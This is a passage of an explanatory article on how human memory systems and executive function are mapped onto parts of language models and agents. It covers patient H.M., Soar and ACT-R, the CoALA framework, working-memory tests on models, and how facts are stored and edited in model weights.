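# Human cognitive analogies in forecasting AI capability

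## Human cognitive systems and the parts of AI they are compared with

Psychologists divide the human mind into systems that do different jobs, including several kinds of memory and a set of control processes that keep behaviour directed towards a goal. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have borrowed this division to describe large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Forecasters also use it to judge what those programs still cannot do.

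### The basic argument

The forecasters argue that because people use faculty X to do task Y, and AI lacks X, AI will not do Y until somebody builds X. For example, a good office assistant improves over the months by remembering past mistakes. A language model on its own keeps no such memory, so the forecasters conclude that language models will not do the assistant's job until someone gives them a memory for events.

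The argument has three premises:

1. X is necessary for Y.
2. AI lacks X.
3. Nothing else can do X's work.

The evidence that X is necessary nearly always comes from people, often people who have lost X. It doesn't show that every possible system needs X, because a machine might do the same task some other way. A forecaster therefore has to argue separately for the last premise, that no substitute exists. Forecasters who accept all three premises can still disagree about dates, because the missing part may be easy or hard to build. In his post *Real AGI*, for example, Seth Herd treats the missing kinds of learning as relatively easy to add.

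### Five human systems

Someone cooking dinner for a friend uses all five of the systems that matter here.

Working memory is the ability to hold and manipulate a small amount of information for a current task. A cook uses it to halve a recipe mentally while keeping count of the spoonfuls already in the bowl.

Semantic memory is memory for facts and concepts, without the occasion on which a person learned them. A cook knows that satay sauce contains peanuts but probably doesn't remember when they learned it. Zhang (2026), in *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings*, illustrates this with the question "Do all birds have wings?", which people can answer without recalling any particular bird.

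Episodic memory is memory of particular events, including their time, place and circumstances. For example, a cook remembers the evening last spring when a friend ate satay and broke out in hives.

Procedural memory is memory for how to do things, including skills and habits. A cook can chop an onion while talking, but would struggle to explain the movement in words.

Executive function is the set of processes that direct thought and action toward a goal. They include planning (starting the rice so that it finishes with the sauce), inhibition (resisting the urge to check the phone) and switching between tasks (leaving the onion half-chopped when a pot boils over).

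Semantic and episodic memory together make up declarative memory, the kind people can put into words. Each also contributes to the other. After enough dinners, the cook may know that the friend can't eat peanuts but have forgotten the evening with the hives. Zhang describes this as events losing their context through repetition and becoming general knowledge.

Most of these definitions are decades old and still standard. The clinical review *Memory in Psychiatric Disorders*, for example, separates episodic from semantic memory in the same way. The grouping of these systems is less settled. Roynard (2026) points out in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* that Google DeepMind's list of cognitive faculties puts working memory under executive functions rather than memory.

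### What H.M. showed

In the first half of the twentieth century, many researchers thought that memory was spread through the cortex and closely linked to perception and intellect. The case of a patient known as H.M. did more than any other to change this view. In 1953 William Scoville, a neurosurgeon in Hartford, Connecticut, removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from H.M., a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. H.M.'s seizures became less disabling, but he could no longer find his way to the bathroom or recognise the hospital staff.

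*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reported that H.M. scored 112 on an IQ test, up from 104 before the operation, and showed no deficit in perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. His memory quotient was 67, where 100 is average. In April 1955 he gave the date as March 1953. Half an hour after lunch with Brenda Milner, the psychologist who tested him, he could not recall having eaten.

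H.M. kept other abilities. *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) reviews five decades of work with him. He could repeat back six or seven digits, as most people can. He once kept a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by rehearsing it with an elaborate mnemonic scheme, then forgot the whole episode when his attention moved on. He forgot faces and abstract designs, which are hard to rehearse, in under a minute. He recognised people who had become famous before his surgery at least as well as healthy people his age did.

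Milner asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. He learned to do it over ten trials and kept the skill across three days, but at the end he did not remember ever having tried.

Squire and Wixted (2011) draw four principles from H.M.'s case in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M*. First, memory is not a single thing, since a motor skill survived. Second, intellect and perception do not need the brain structures H.M. lost. Third, holding information in mind for a short time does not need them either. Fourth, those structures cannot be the final store for old memories, which are presumably in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

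H.M.'s case alone is not enough evidence for the whole five-part scheme, because a patient may fail one test and pass another only because the first is harder. A double dissociation is stronger evidence. In a double dissociation, damage to one part of the brain impairs the first ability and spares the second, while damage elsewhere does the reverse. *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations* explains this logic and adds that executive function and working memory "initially seemed to remain intact" in patients like H.M., but argues that later work makes the boundaries less clear.

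H.M.'s case is weak evidence that memory for facts is separate from memory for events, because he had trouble learning both. Ten months after his family moved house, he still did not know the new address. The case of Kent Cochrane, a Canadian who had a motorcycle accident in 1981, is stronger evidence. He kept his general knowledge but could not recall a single event from his own past.

Even the star-tracing result is open to dispute. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, argue that H.M. did not acquire a skill in the ordinary sense. His movements became more precise, an improvement they call motor acuity, but the experimenters had to tell him what to do at each session. Similarly, a tennis player with good strokes who had to be told how to play at every match would not have mastered tennis. On this view, skills depend on both procedural memory and factual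 knowledge, so a forecaster who treats "skills" as one faculty is combining two.

The operations give mixed support to the necessity premise. H.M. had an above-average IQ, but his family could not trust him to find his way home alone, so his intelligence did not make up for his memory loss. But jobs differ in how much memory they need, and Scoville and Milner also describe A.Z., a woman with a smaller removal and a moderately severe memory defect, who left hospital and earned her living as a domestic worker. After two days at one house, she knew its address but not yet her employer's name.

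### Soar and ACT-R

Long before language models, some researchers tried to build the whole set of human cognitive systems in software. A cognitive architecture is a model of the fixed parts of a mind, such as its memories and control processes, and how they work together. The two best known are Soar and ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought—Rational).

Both run on production rules, which pair a condition with an action. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon illustrated the idea in 1972 with a thermostat: IF the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, THEN turn on the furnace. A larger program has many such rules and needs a way to choose between them when several fit the situation at once.

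Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, describe how Soar does this. Its working memory holds current perceptions, goals and intermediate results. Its long-term memory has a procedural part (the rules), a semantic part (facts) and an episodic part (records of the agent's past behaviour). Soar then repeats a cycle:

1. It checks the conditions of its rules against working memory.
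2. Matching rules propose possible actions and rank them.
3. It selects the best action.
4. Further rules carry that action out, by changing a memory or sending a motor command.

In the kitchen, working memory might contain "goal: dinner at seven", "onion half chopped" and "pot boiling over". One rule proposes more chopping, another proposes turning down the heat, and turning down the heat ranks higher. If no action qualifies, or several tie, Soar reaches what its designers call an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it, which is how it breaks large problems into smaller ones. Soar can also learn by storing new facts and experiences, by giving more weight to rules that led to good outcomes, and by writing new rules.

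ACT-R stores facts as "chunks", small bundles of linked symbols. One chunk might link three, four and seven to record that 3 + 4 = 7. Rules are stored in a separate procedural module, which exchanges information with the other modules through buffers. When the goal is to add two digits, a rule retrieves the right chunk and then sets a subgoal of writing down the answer. Zhang objects that such a rule is hardly procedural memory in the everyday sense, since knowing how to use a sum is closer to understanding arithmetic than to riding a bicycle.

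Zhang also complains that classic architectures mostly left out episodic memory, which forecasters now often name as essential. Soar, one of the most ambitious attempts to build a complete mind, did eventually get an episodic store, but the work that Sumers and colleagues cite for it dates from 2007, some twenty years after the first papers on Soar.

According to Sumers and colleagues, cognitive architectures became less popular in AI because they worked only where a programmer could describe the world in logical statements, and because they needed many hand-written rules. Language models removed both obstacles, since they accept any text and learn from data what tends to follow what.

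### Transformers and agents

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then computes a probability for each possible next token given all the earlier ones, written P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A step in the network called attention updates each token's representation with information from the tokens before it, weighted by how relevant they are. Other steps transform each token's representation separately.

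The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the network responds. Training adjusts them over a huge body of text so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Further training rewards useful answers or correct solutions. In most models, the weights stay fixed after deployment.

The context window is the text and other input that a model can process at one time: instructions, the conversation so far, documents and what the model has already written in its reply. The model retains no input from one call to the next, so chatbot software resends the earlier messages with each new one to let the model follow the conversation.

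A language model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, instructions and stored records so that it can carry out tasks. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write one step of the loop as two equations, here for a single agent:

mₜ = R(Mₜ, oₜ, Q)

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q)

Q is the task, oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, and Mₜ is everything in its memory store. The retrieval procedure R searches the store and returns a small relevant part, mₜ. The model, acting as the policy π, chooses an action aₜ based on the task, oₜ and mₜ. The agent may then store anything worth keeping from the result, merging duplicates and resolving conflicts.

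Suppose the agent has to plan Friday's dinner for Ana. It searches its store for "Ana" and finds a note from March that she reacted to peanuts. The software copies the note into the context window, and the model picks a recipe without peanuts and orders the ingredients through a supermarket's website. The agent then saves a record of the order. If the search misses the note, the model has no information about the allergy.

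Much therefore depends on how R ranks the records. Many systems turn each record into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then look for the closest match to the query. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of characters in a small town, combined three scores: how recent an event was, how important the model rated it, and how relevant it was to the present situation.

### The common mapping

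The mapping between human cognitive systems and parts of AI usually comes from CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents), a framework that Sumers and colleagues proposed in 2023. They argued that a language model resembles a production system because both turn one string of text into another, and that the memories and decision cycles built around production systems could therefore organise agents too.

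CoALA spread quickly. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) presents it as a promising path toward more general AI, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) repeats its four types of memory. Roynard criticises it but calls it the standard reference for agent memory. In *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), Jia, Li and colleagues make a related comparison, matching the parts of an AI system to regions of the brain.

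| Human system | Usual AI counterpart | Place in CoALA | Brain region in *The AI Hippocampus* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Context window | A data structure that lasts across calls to the model; each prompt uses part of it | Prefrontal cortex, matched with an agent's scratchpad |
| Semantic memory | Weights | A separate store of facts, such as a text database | Neocortex, matched with the weights |
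| Procedural memory | Weights | The weights and the agent's own code | Neocortex, matched with the weights |
| Episodic memory | Retrieval from stored records | A store of the agent's earlier experience | Hippocampus, matched with retrieval |
| Executive function | Control loop, or reasoning learned in training | No module of that name; a decision procedure proposes, evaluates and selects actions | Prefrontal cortex, matched with an agent's planning and control of memory |

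The last row has two counterparts because the way agents work has changed. Early agents relied on hand-written code to plan and check each step. Hu and colleagues note that by the end of 2025, reinforcement learning had put much of the reasoning and tool use into the model's weights.

The columns differ in ways that affect claims that AI lacks a particular cognitive system. According to Sumers and colleagues, an agent that looks things up in Wikipedia has a semantic memory, but it has no episodic memory until it starts recording its own experiences. According to Jia and colleagues, the same agent has an artificial hippocampus, the part associated with episodic memory. The claim that AI "has no episodic memory" could therefore be true under one scheme and false under the other, even though the agent's abilities are the same.

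Some researchers would drop the human labels. Hu and colleagues find "long-term" and "short-term" memory too coarse for current agents, because a single store may serve as both, depending on when the agent reads and writes it. They instead sort agent memory by use into factual, experiential and working memory.

Roynard argues that the labels lead engineers to copy the wrong things. The database NornicDB, for example, imitates human forgetting by giving episodic records a half-life of 7 days, semantic records 69 days and procedural records 693 days. But a research finding does not become less true in ten weeks, so it should stay in the store until a better finding replaces it. Roynard faults CoALA for naming facts and experiences separately without specifying how differently a system should update them.

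Agents are also compared with computers instead of brains. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* cites a survey by Mi and colleagues that likens the context window to a computer's main memory and databases to its disk. By that comparison, agents lack a cache, a small, fast store for frequently used data. A forecaster who starts from the brain will list different missing parts from one who starts from the computer, and neither list is evidence that a missing part limits what agents can do.

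### Same function, different mechanism

David Marr, a British neuroscientist, provided a way to specify what such comparisons compare. Patients like H.M. may have influenced his 1971 theory of the hippocampus, according to the commentary *Memory, modelling and Marr*. In his book *Vision* (1982), Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register and a shopkeeper with a pencil both add, so they match at the computational level. They may use different number systems and procedures, which would be a difference at the algorithmic level. They also differ at the implementation level, because the register uses wheels or transistors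 and the shopkeeper uses neurons.

Most of the mapping in the table holds only at the computational level. For example, working memory and the context window both keep material available for the current task. But H.M. had to rehearse his three digits and lost them when someone distracted him, whereas text stays in the context window word for word until the software removes it.

Retrieval and the hippocampus differ even more. In a computer model that Pablo Alvarez and Larry Squire published in 1994, which Zhang describes, the hippocampal area holds an index to patterns in two areas of cortex, rather than the memory itself. Reactivating those patterns slowly strengthens the direct links between them, until the memory can be recalled without the hippocampal area. An agent's store usually holds the record itself, often as plain text, and copies it into the context window on request. Looking up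 Ana's allergy does not change the agent's weights, however often it happens. Developers could train the weights on the stored records, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on new material.

CoALA follows the architectures that inspired it just as loosely. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) observes that it has no formal counterpart to the way Soar turns solved problems into new rules, or to ACT-R's formulas for how easily a chunk is retrieved.

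The claim that AI lacks a human cognitive system can mean that AI has no part built like that system, which is usually true and easy to show, or that AI cannot do what the system does, which must be tested. The first claim implies the second only if nothing else can do what the human system does.

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they tried to reproduce H.M.'s amnesia in animals. Scoville performed the operation on monkeys, which then learned tasks that H.M. could not. For years this looked like a reason to doubt the findings from H.M. According to Squire, researchers eventually concluded that the monkeys had lost the same faculty as H.M. but had passed the tests without it. On a task such as telling two visual patterns apart, a monkey learns gradually, over hundreds of trials, by forming a habit that depends on a different part of the brain, the basal ganglia. In 1978 Mortimer Mishkin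 reported that monkeys with such damage failed a task in which they saw an object once and, after a delay, had to choose a new object over it. Gradual learning could not help them on this task.

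## Working memory and the context window

The context window holds far more than human working memory does, but working memory also includes using information, which a large window does not guarantee. A young adult can keep three to five unrelated items in mind, whereas *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested language models with windows of 8,000 to 2 million tokens. When a list gave 300 successive values for each of 46 categories, the average model named a category's latest value only 3% of the time.

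### Baddeley's components

In the 1960s, many psychologists believed that a single short-term store passed information to long-term memory and also served as the workspace for thinking. In *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, Alan Baddeley (2021), a British psychologist who helped replace this view, recalls a few patients with damage to the left side of the brain who could repeat only about two digits. If the short-term store were the workspace for all thought, they should have been severely disabled. But they spoke and reasoned normally and could still form long-term memories, the reverse of H.M.'s pattern.

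Such patients were rare, so Baddeley and Graham Hitch overloaded the short-term memory of healthy students instead. The students repeated up to eight digits aloud while solving reasoning problems. If short-term memory were a single store, eight digits should have filled it and stopped the reasoning. The students took about 50% longer to solve the problems, but their error rate stayed at about 5%.

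Baddeley and Hitch proposed that working memory has three components. The phonological loop holds speech sounds, which fade unless the person repeats them, aloud or silently. The visuospatial sketchpad holds images and locations. The central executive directs attention and uses the two stores.

The evidence for the loop comes from recall errors. People recalled about 90% of the words in lists of five one-syllable words, but only about 50% when each word had five syllables and took longer to rehearse. The difference disappeared when they had to keep saying "the", which blocks silent rehearsal. Baddeley got the idea for testing the sketchpad while driving on a Californian freeway, when he pictured an American football game on the radio and noticed he was weaving between lanes. In the laboratory, following a moving spot of light disrupted visuospatial memory but not verbal memory.

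Baddeley later added a fourth component, the episodic buffer, which combines sounds, images and meanings into one scene or story. He needed it to explain how two patients with dense amnesia could retell a short story immediately after hearing it. The story was too long for the phonological loop, and the patients could not have stored it in long-term memory.

### Cowan's four chunks

The psychologist Nelson Cowan treats working memory as the active part of long-term memory, with attention focused on a small portion of it. In *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010), he puts the limit at three to five meaningful items in young adults. Baddeley regards Cowan's model as broadly similar to his own. However, *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* notes that Baddeley places the limits in separate stores, while many other researchers place them in attention.

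The items in Cowan's estimate are chunks, groups that a person remembers as one unit because they are linked in long-term memory. The digits 1-9-4-5-1-9-6-9 are eight chunks to a young child and two to an adult who recognises the years. Chunking helps explain why George Miller's estimate from the 1950s was higher, at about seven. In many tests, researchers can't tell how many chunks people have formed, and Cowan arrived at an average of four by concentrating on tests where they could. A chunk can be as small as a digit or as large as a familiar recipe, so there is no way to convert four chunks into a number of tokens.

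Researchers still disagree about what limits working memory. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity in a prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia circuit* describes the two main views. One is that people have about four slots and guess when the slots run out. The other is that any number of items can share a fixed resource, so each additional item makes memory of the rest less precise.

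Interference between items also affects working memory. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of different lengths and then tested them on one word. People made more errors on longer lists. When they were wrong, they mostly chose another word from the same list and very rarely one from outside it, so they remembered the words but lost track of where each one went.

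### How attention reads the context

A transformer has no small store of this kind. At every step it can draw on every token in the window through attention, which works as follows:

1. The network multiplies each token's representation by three learned matrices to get three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query describes what is relevant at this position, the key describes what the token offers for matching, and the value is the content that the token passes on.
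2. The network compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a score.
3. It divides each score by √d, where d is the length of a key. Longer lists tend to give larger scores, which would push almost all the weight onto one token.
4. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one.
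5. The network uses these results as weights to average the values.

With all the queries, keys and values stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Suppose a model is planning dinner for Ana, and the tokens "peanuts", "Ana" and "Friday" have scores of 4, 2 and 0 after the division. Their weights are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the output is mostly the content of "peanuts". A transformer has many layers, each with several attention heads that do this calculation with different matrices.

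A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. They stay the same as the text grows, so software stores them instead of recomputing them for each new token. In a model with 32 layers, eight sets of keys and values per layer and 128 numbers in each key or value, every token adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers. At two bytes per number, 100,000 tokens take up about 13 gigabytes and a million tokens about 131. Doubling the input doubles this storage and roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens.

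A listener has to rehearse a list to remember it, but a model can look at every item at once, like a person with the list on the table. Softmax gives every token some weight, however, so irrelevant tokens always contribute a little. If one token's score is 4 higher than those of K others, its weight is 1/(1 + Ke⁻⁴), which is 0.85 with ten others but only 0.05 with a thousand. In a long context, irrelevant tokens could therefore outweigh the right item, unless training has taught the model to score that item much further above the rest.

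### Human memory tests for models

Psychologists often measure working memory with the n-back task. People see a series of letters and say for each one whether it matches the letter n places earlier. In 2-back, the last letter of T-R-T is a match. Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) gave this task to ChatGPT in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* and reported a capacity limit of around three, similar to the human limit.

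Part of that result came from the model misunderstanding the task. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had eight models write out the letter from n places back, which showed which letters each model was comparing. On 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter only 9% of the time, because it was doing 1-back. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original result, scored 51%. Models at its level tended to start correctly and then drift towards an easier version of the task as their mistakes built up. Llama 3.1 70B scored 99%. After worked examples of increasing difficulty, it named 72% of the letters correctly on 10-back, far beyond a human-like limit of three.

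Models also score higher than people on other tests. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families with people on a set of standard tests, using approximate human scores from published studies.

| Test | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Remembering numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
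| Remembering words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| Repeating 50 digits in order | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeating 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% |

People can typically repeat about seven digits forwards and five backwards. The models easily beat both figures, but their accuracy fell when they had to reverse the list. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports the same contrast in 15 frontier models, which were almost perfect forwards, but their accuracy dropped sharply backwards. Models that did better backwards also tended to do better on two tests of abstract reasoning, much as working memory and reasoning are correlated in people.

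### Why models make human-like errors

On n-back, the wrong answers that most tempt people are lures, letters that match the current one but appeared one place too early or too late. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), Dongyu Gong, who was also first author on the ChatGPT study, used a method that could locate this error inside a model. Gong tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. On 2-back, the median model answered "match" to 79% of lures next to the target position and to 4% of other non-matching letters.

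Gong measured performance by d′, the distance between a model's responses to matches and to non-matches in units of their spread. A d′ of 0 means the model performed at chance. The median d′ fell from 2.57 on 1-back to 0.91 on 4-back and 0.52 on 6-back.

Gong found little evidence that diluted attention explains the models' errors. When models missed a true match on 2-back, the attention heads responsible for the task gave a neighbouring line more weight than the target only 16% of the time. With lures, the heads did put their weight on the wrong letter, as expected of heads that match letters. But the network also contained the information needed to reject the lure. A simple classifier that read the network's internal activity correctly identified 95% of the lures that had fooled the model.

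Gong then sharpened the heads' attention directly, which raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letters the distractors were raised it by 0.60, while removing the same amount of random information had almost no effect. On 3-back, the largest model's d′ rose from 1.60 to 3.38. The method identifies the cause, but it isn't a practical fix because it requires knowing the right position in advance.

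*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) also traces the errors to interference between items. The paper adds that even a two-layer transformer can learn such tasks perfectly. The limit must therefore come from what large models learn in ordinary training, since the transformer design doesn't require it.

This is better evidence of a shared cause than similar scores would be, because Oberauer's participants also confused items they still remembered. But Gong did not test people, and points out that we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a person retrieved the wrong item or misused the right one. The models were also small by the standards of 2026 and had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

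### Keeping track of changing values

Real tasks seldom resemble n-back, but many involve facts that change. A hospital record might list a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, and a doctor wants the latest reading. Wang and Sun (2025) tested this pattern in *Unable to Forget* by giving models a stream of entries in 46 categories, with 3 to 400 values per category in mixed order, and asking for the latest value in each.

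Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values, and the models often gave old values instead of the correct ones. To check that input length was not the cause, Wang and Sun held it constant and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two categories and below 5% with 46. Among 30 open models, larger ones did better, but context window length made no detectable difference.

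Wang and Sun cite earlier laboratory studies in which people's accuracy, unlike the models', levels off as old values accumulate, and in which people can deliberately forget material when told to. Telling the models to forget earlier values barely helped, and their errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. Wang and Sun had more success when they inserted a fake question and answer partway through, so that the earlier entries looked like a finished task. With this insertion, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 values as it had after 30 to 45 without it.

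Chattaraj and Raj's 2026 results cast doubt on Wang and Sun's suggestion that this weakness is inherent in transformers. Chattaraj and Raj ran a similar test on 39 models, asking for either the first or the latest value in each category, and scored each model by the area under its accuracy curve, with a maximum of about 188. For latest values, OpenAI's o1 scored 22 and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170, so at least one large language model had largely overcome the problem at the loads tested.

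All 39 models did better on first values than on latest ones. In human experiments with paired items, new material usually disrupts old memories more than old memories disrupt new ones, though this depends on the experiment's design. The models' mistakes did resemble those of Oberauer's participants in one respect. When the models got the latest value wrong, they gave a value from outside the list only 0.2% of the time. Wang and Sun, however, found that invented values became common at high loads.

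Even when models and people behave very similarly, the causes can differ. Wang and Sun found that models had more trouble retrieving longer values, and compared this with Baddeley's finding that people recall fewer long words than short ones. But the human effect depends on silent rehearsal, which models do not do. Wang and Sun also lengthened the values by joining several words together, so the models had more items to reproduce as well as longer ones.

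### A loose mapping

Some comparisons borrow the names of Baddeley's components without their properties. *Memanto* (Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues, 2026) presents a commercial memory system for agents and matches the phonological loop to the tokens in the context window, the sketchpad to structured records for retrieval, and the central executive to the agent's reasoning and control.

The context window lacks almost every property that led Baddeley to propose the phonological loop. Tokens do not fade without rehearsal, and the window holds text of every kind, whereas the loop is specialised for speech. Damage to the two also has very different effects. A model that lost the tokens in its window would no longer have the question it had to answer, but an Italian patient known as PV had normal general cognition even though a stroke had severely impaired her loop. She learned pairs of Italian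 words at the usual rate but could not learn any of eight Russian words. Baddeley concluded that the loop is mainly useful for learning new words.

None of this affects how well Memanto works, because its search method does not depend on the comparison. But the comparison would mislead a forecaster who used research on the loop to predict the effects of a larger context window. Hu and colleagues use "working memory" more safely, as a name for the job of managing an agent's workspace during a single task.

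### Nominal and effective context length

A model's nominal context length is the largest input it accepts. Its effective context length is the largest input with which it can still do a given task to a given standard, such as 90% accuracy. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points to repeated failures to find information that was well within the nominal length, and notes that performance falls with more competing information as well as with greater distance.

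Effective length also depends on the question. Chattaraj and Raj asked models for either the first or the latest values after identical lists. The average model gave 96% of first values correctly with 2,300 entries and 73% with 4,600, so at a standard of 90%, its effective length for first values was between the two. For latest values, accuracy was 94% with 138 entries and 3% with 13,800. They also found no statistical relationship between a model's nominal length and its resistance to interference when recalling first values.

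A longer context window lets a model take in material that previously had to be split or summarised. If a restaurant's records grow from 100,000 tokens to a million, a model with a million-token window can receive them all, but it may not report the current stock of rice correctly after a thousand deliveries and meals. A forecaster can better judge whether it will by testing its accuracy at the intended length, with as many outdated figures as the real records contain. The same caution applies to forecasts that rely on long contexts to replace long-term memory.

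Low scores on these tests do not show that an agent will fail at the job either, because the tests measure what a model can do with the list alone. An agent with tools can keep a table and overwrite the stock of rice after each change, so no old figures remain to interfere. It can also reverse a list of digits with one line of code. People use pencil and paper in much the same way to make up for the four-chunk limit of their working memory.

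## Semantic memory and knowledge stored in model weights

A language model can name the capital of Burkina Faso from the question alone because training stored the answer in its weights. Forecasters compare this store of facts to human semantic memory, and some treat semantic memory as a faculty that AI already has. Models store more facts than any person does. But they often output a guess when their weights lack the answer, and facts stored in fixed weights don't update when the world changes.

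### How people form general knowledge

A child learns what birds have in common by seeing many sparrows, ducks and parrots. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained why this learning has to be slow. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus records an event at once, while the neocortex changes only slightly with each experience. They showed why with a small neural network that had already learned about several animals and plants. When they trained it only on penguins, birds that swim but cannot fly, it lost some of what it had learned about other animals. It learned about penguins without this loss when they mixed them with the old examples. Jia and colleagues draw on this theory when they liken a model's weights to the neocortex.

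People can also gain general knowledge with very little memory for events. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997) described three young people with damage to the hippocampus from birth or childhood. They could not reliably say what they had done that day, but they attended mainstream schools, learned to read and had low-average to average factual knowledge. They are perhaps the closest human parallel to a language model, which stores many facts but has no memory of learning them.

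### Semantic dementia

The opposite pattern also occurs. In 1975 Elizabeth Warrington, a British neuropsychologist, described three patients who had lost much of their knowledge of words and objects but kept most of their other abilities. The condition, later named semantic dementia, results from a gradual loss of tissue at the front of the temporal lobes.

Patients usually lose specific knowledge first. A patient may call a robin "a bird", later "an animal", and eventually have no word for it. When Sasha Bozeat and colleagues (2003) asked patients to draw a picture shortly after seeing it, one drew a duck with four legs. The patient still knew what most animals look like but no longer knew how birds differ.

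These patients often remember recent events fairly well. Kim Graham and colleagues (2000) showed patients photographs of objects and later tested whether they recognised them. The patients did well with identical photographs, even of objects they could no longer identify, but badly when the second photograph showed a different example of the same kind of object, such as another telephone. They could not use the knowledge that both objects were telephones.

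People with semantic dementia and Kent Cochrane, who kept his general knowledge but lost his memory of events, together provide a double dissociation. It is imperfect, because people with semantic dementia often recall their distant past poorly, but it supports the forecasters' assumption that a system can have a good memory for facts and none for events.

### How training puts facts into weights

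Training teaches a model facts by raising p, the probability that it gives to the token that actually came next. The training software measures the remaining error as a loss:

loss = −ln p

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.9. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the probability eventually reaches 0.9, the loss falls to 0.1. The model learns the fact because it helps to predict the text, so nobody has to label the sentence as a fact about geography.

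One sentence usually changes little, so the number of repetitions matters. Jia and colleagues review work by Lu and colleagues (2024), who modelled the number of facts a network holds as:

C = C* − αe^(−β × epochs)

An epoch is one pass through the training data. C* is the most facts the model could hold after unlimited training, and α and β are constants. Each pass closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to C*, so each adds fewer facts than the last. C* grows in proportion to model size. Lu and colleagues concluded that a model could hardly memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, through ordinary training.

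Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) estimated that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with seven billion weights could store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined. But reaching that capacity took about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, and with 100 exposures the capacity was about one bit per weight. A model may therefore have room for an obscure fact and still not learn it, whereas a person can learn a friend's new address by hearing it once.

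### Evidence for key-value storage

Much of this knowledge appears to be in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token's representation separately. A feed-forward layer computes:

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the token's current representation, a list of numbers. The layer compares x with each row of K, called a key, to get a score. The function f typically sets negative scores to zero or close to it. The layer then multiplies each row of V, called a value, by its score and adds up the results. Attention also uses keys and values, but it computes them from the text in the context window, whereas in a feed-forward layer they are part of the weights.

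Mor Geva and colleagues (2021) looked for the text that most strongly activated individual keys in a 16-layer model. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. They also checked how often a value's most likely token matched the token that followed its key's most activating text. The match rate was close to zero in the lower layers and rose to 3.5% in the upper ones. That is thousands of times better than chance, but it means few individual rows contain a complete fact.

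Models also use attention to recall facts. Geva and colleagues (2023), in another study described by Jia and colleagues, blocked parts of a model while it answered factual questions. They found that early feed-forward layers added information to the representation of the question's subject, and attention in later layers extracted the answer from it. Other researchers trace "knowledge circuits" through both kinds of layer. A fact is therefore probably spread along a path through the network.

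### Editing a fact

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find individual facts and change them. To find one, they used a method called causal tracing:

1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which it answered "Seattle", and recorded its internal activity.
2. They ran the prompt again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that the model lost the answer.
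3. They restored the original activity in one place at a time and checked where this brought "Seattle" back.

The middle feed-forward layers had the strongest effect, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues then changed one matrix of weights, W, in such a layer:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

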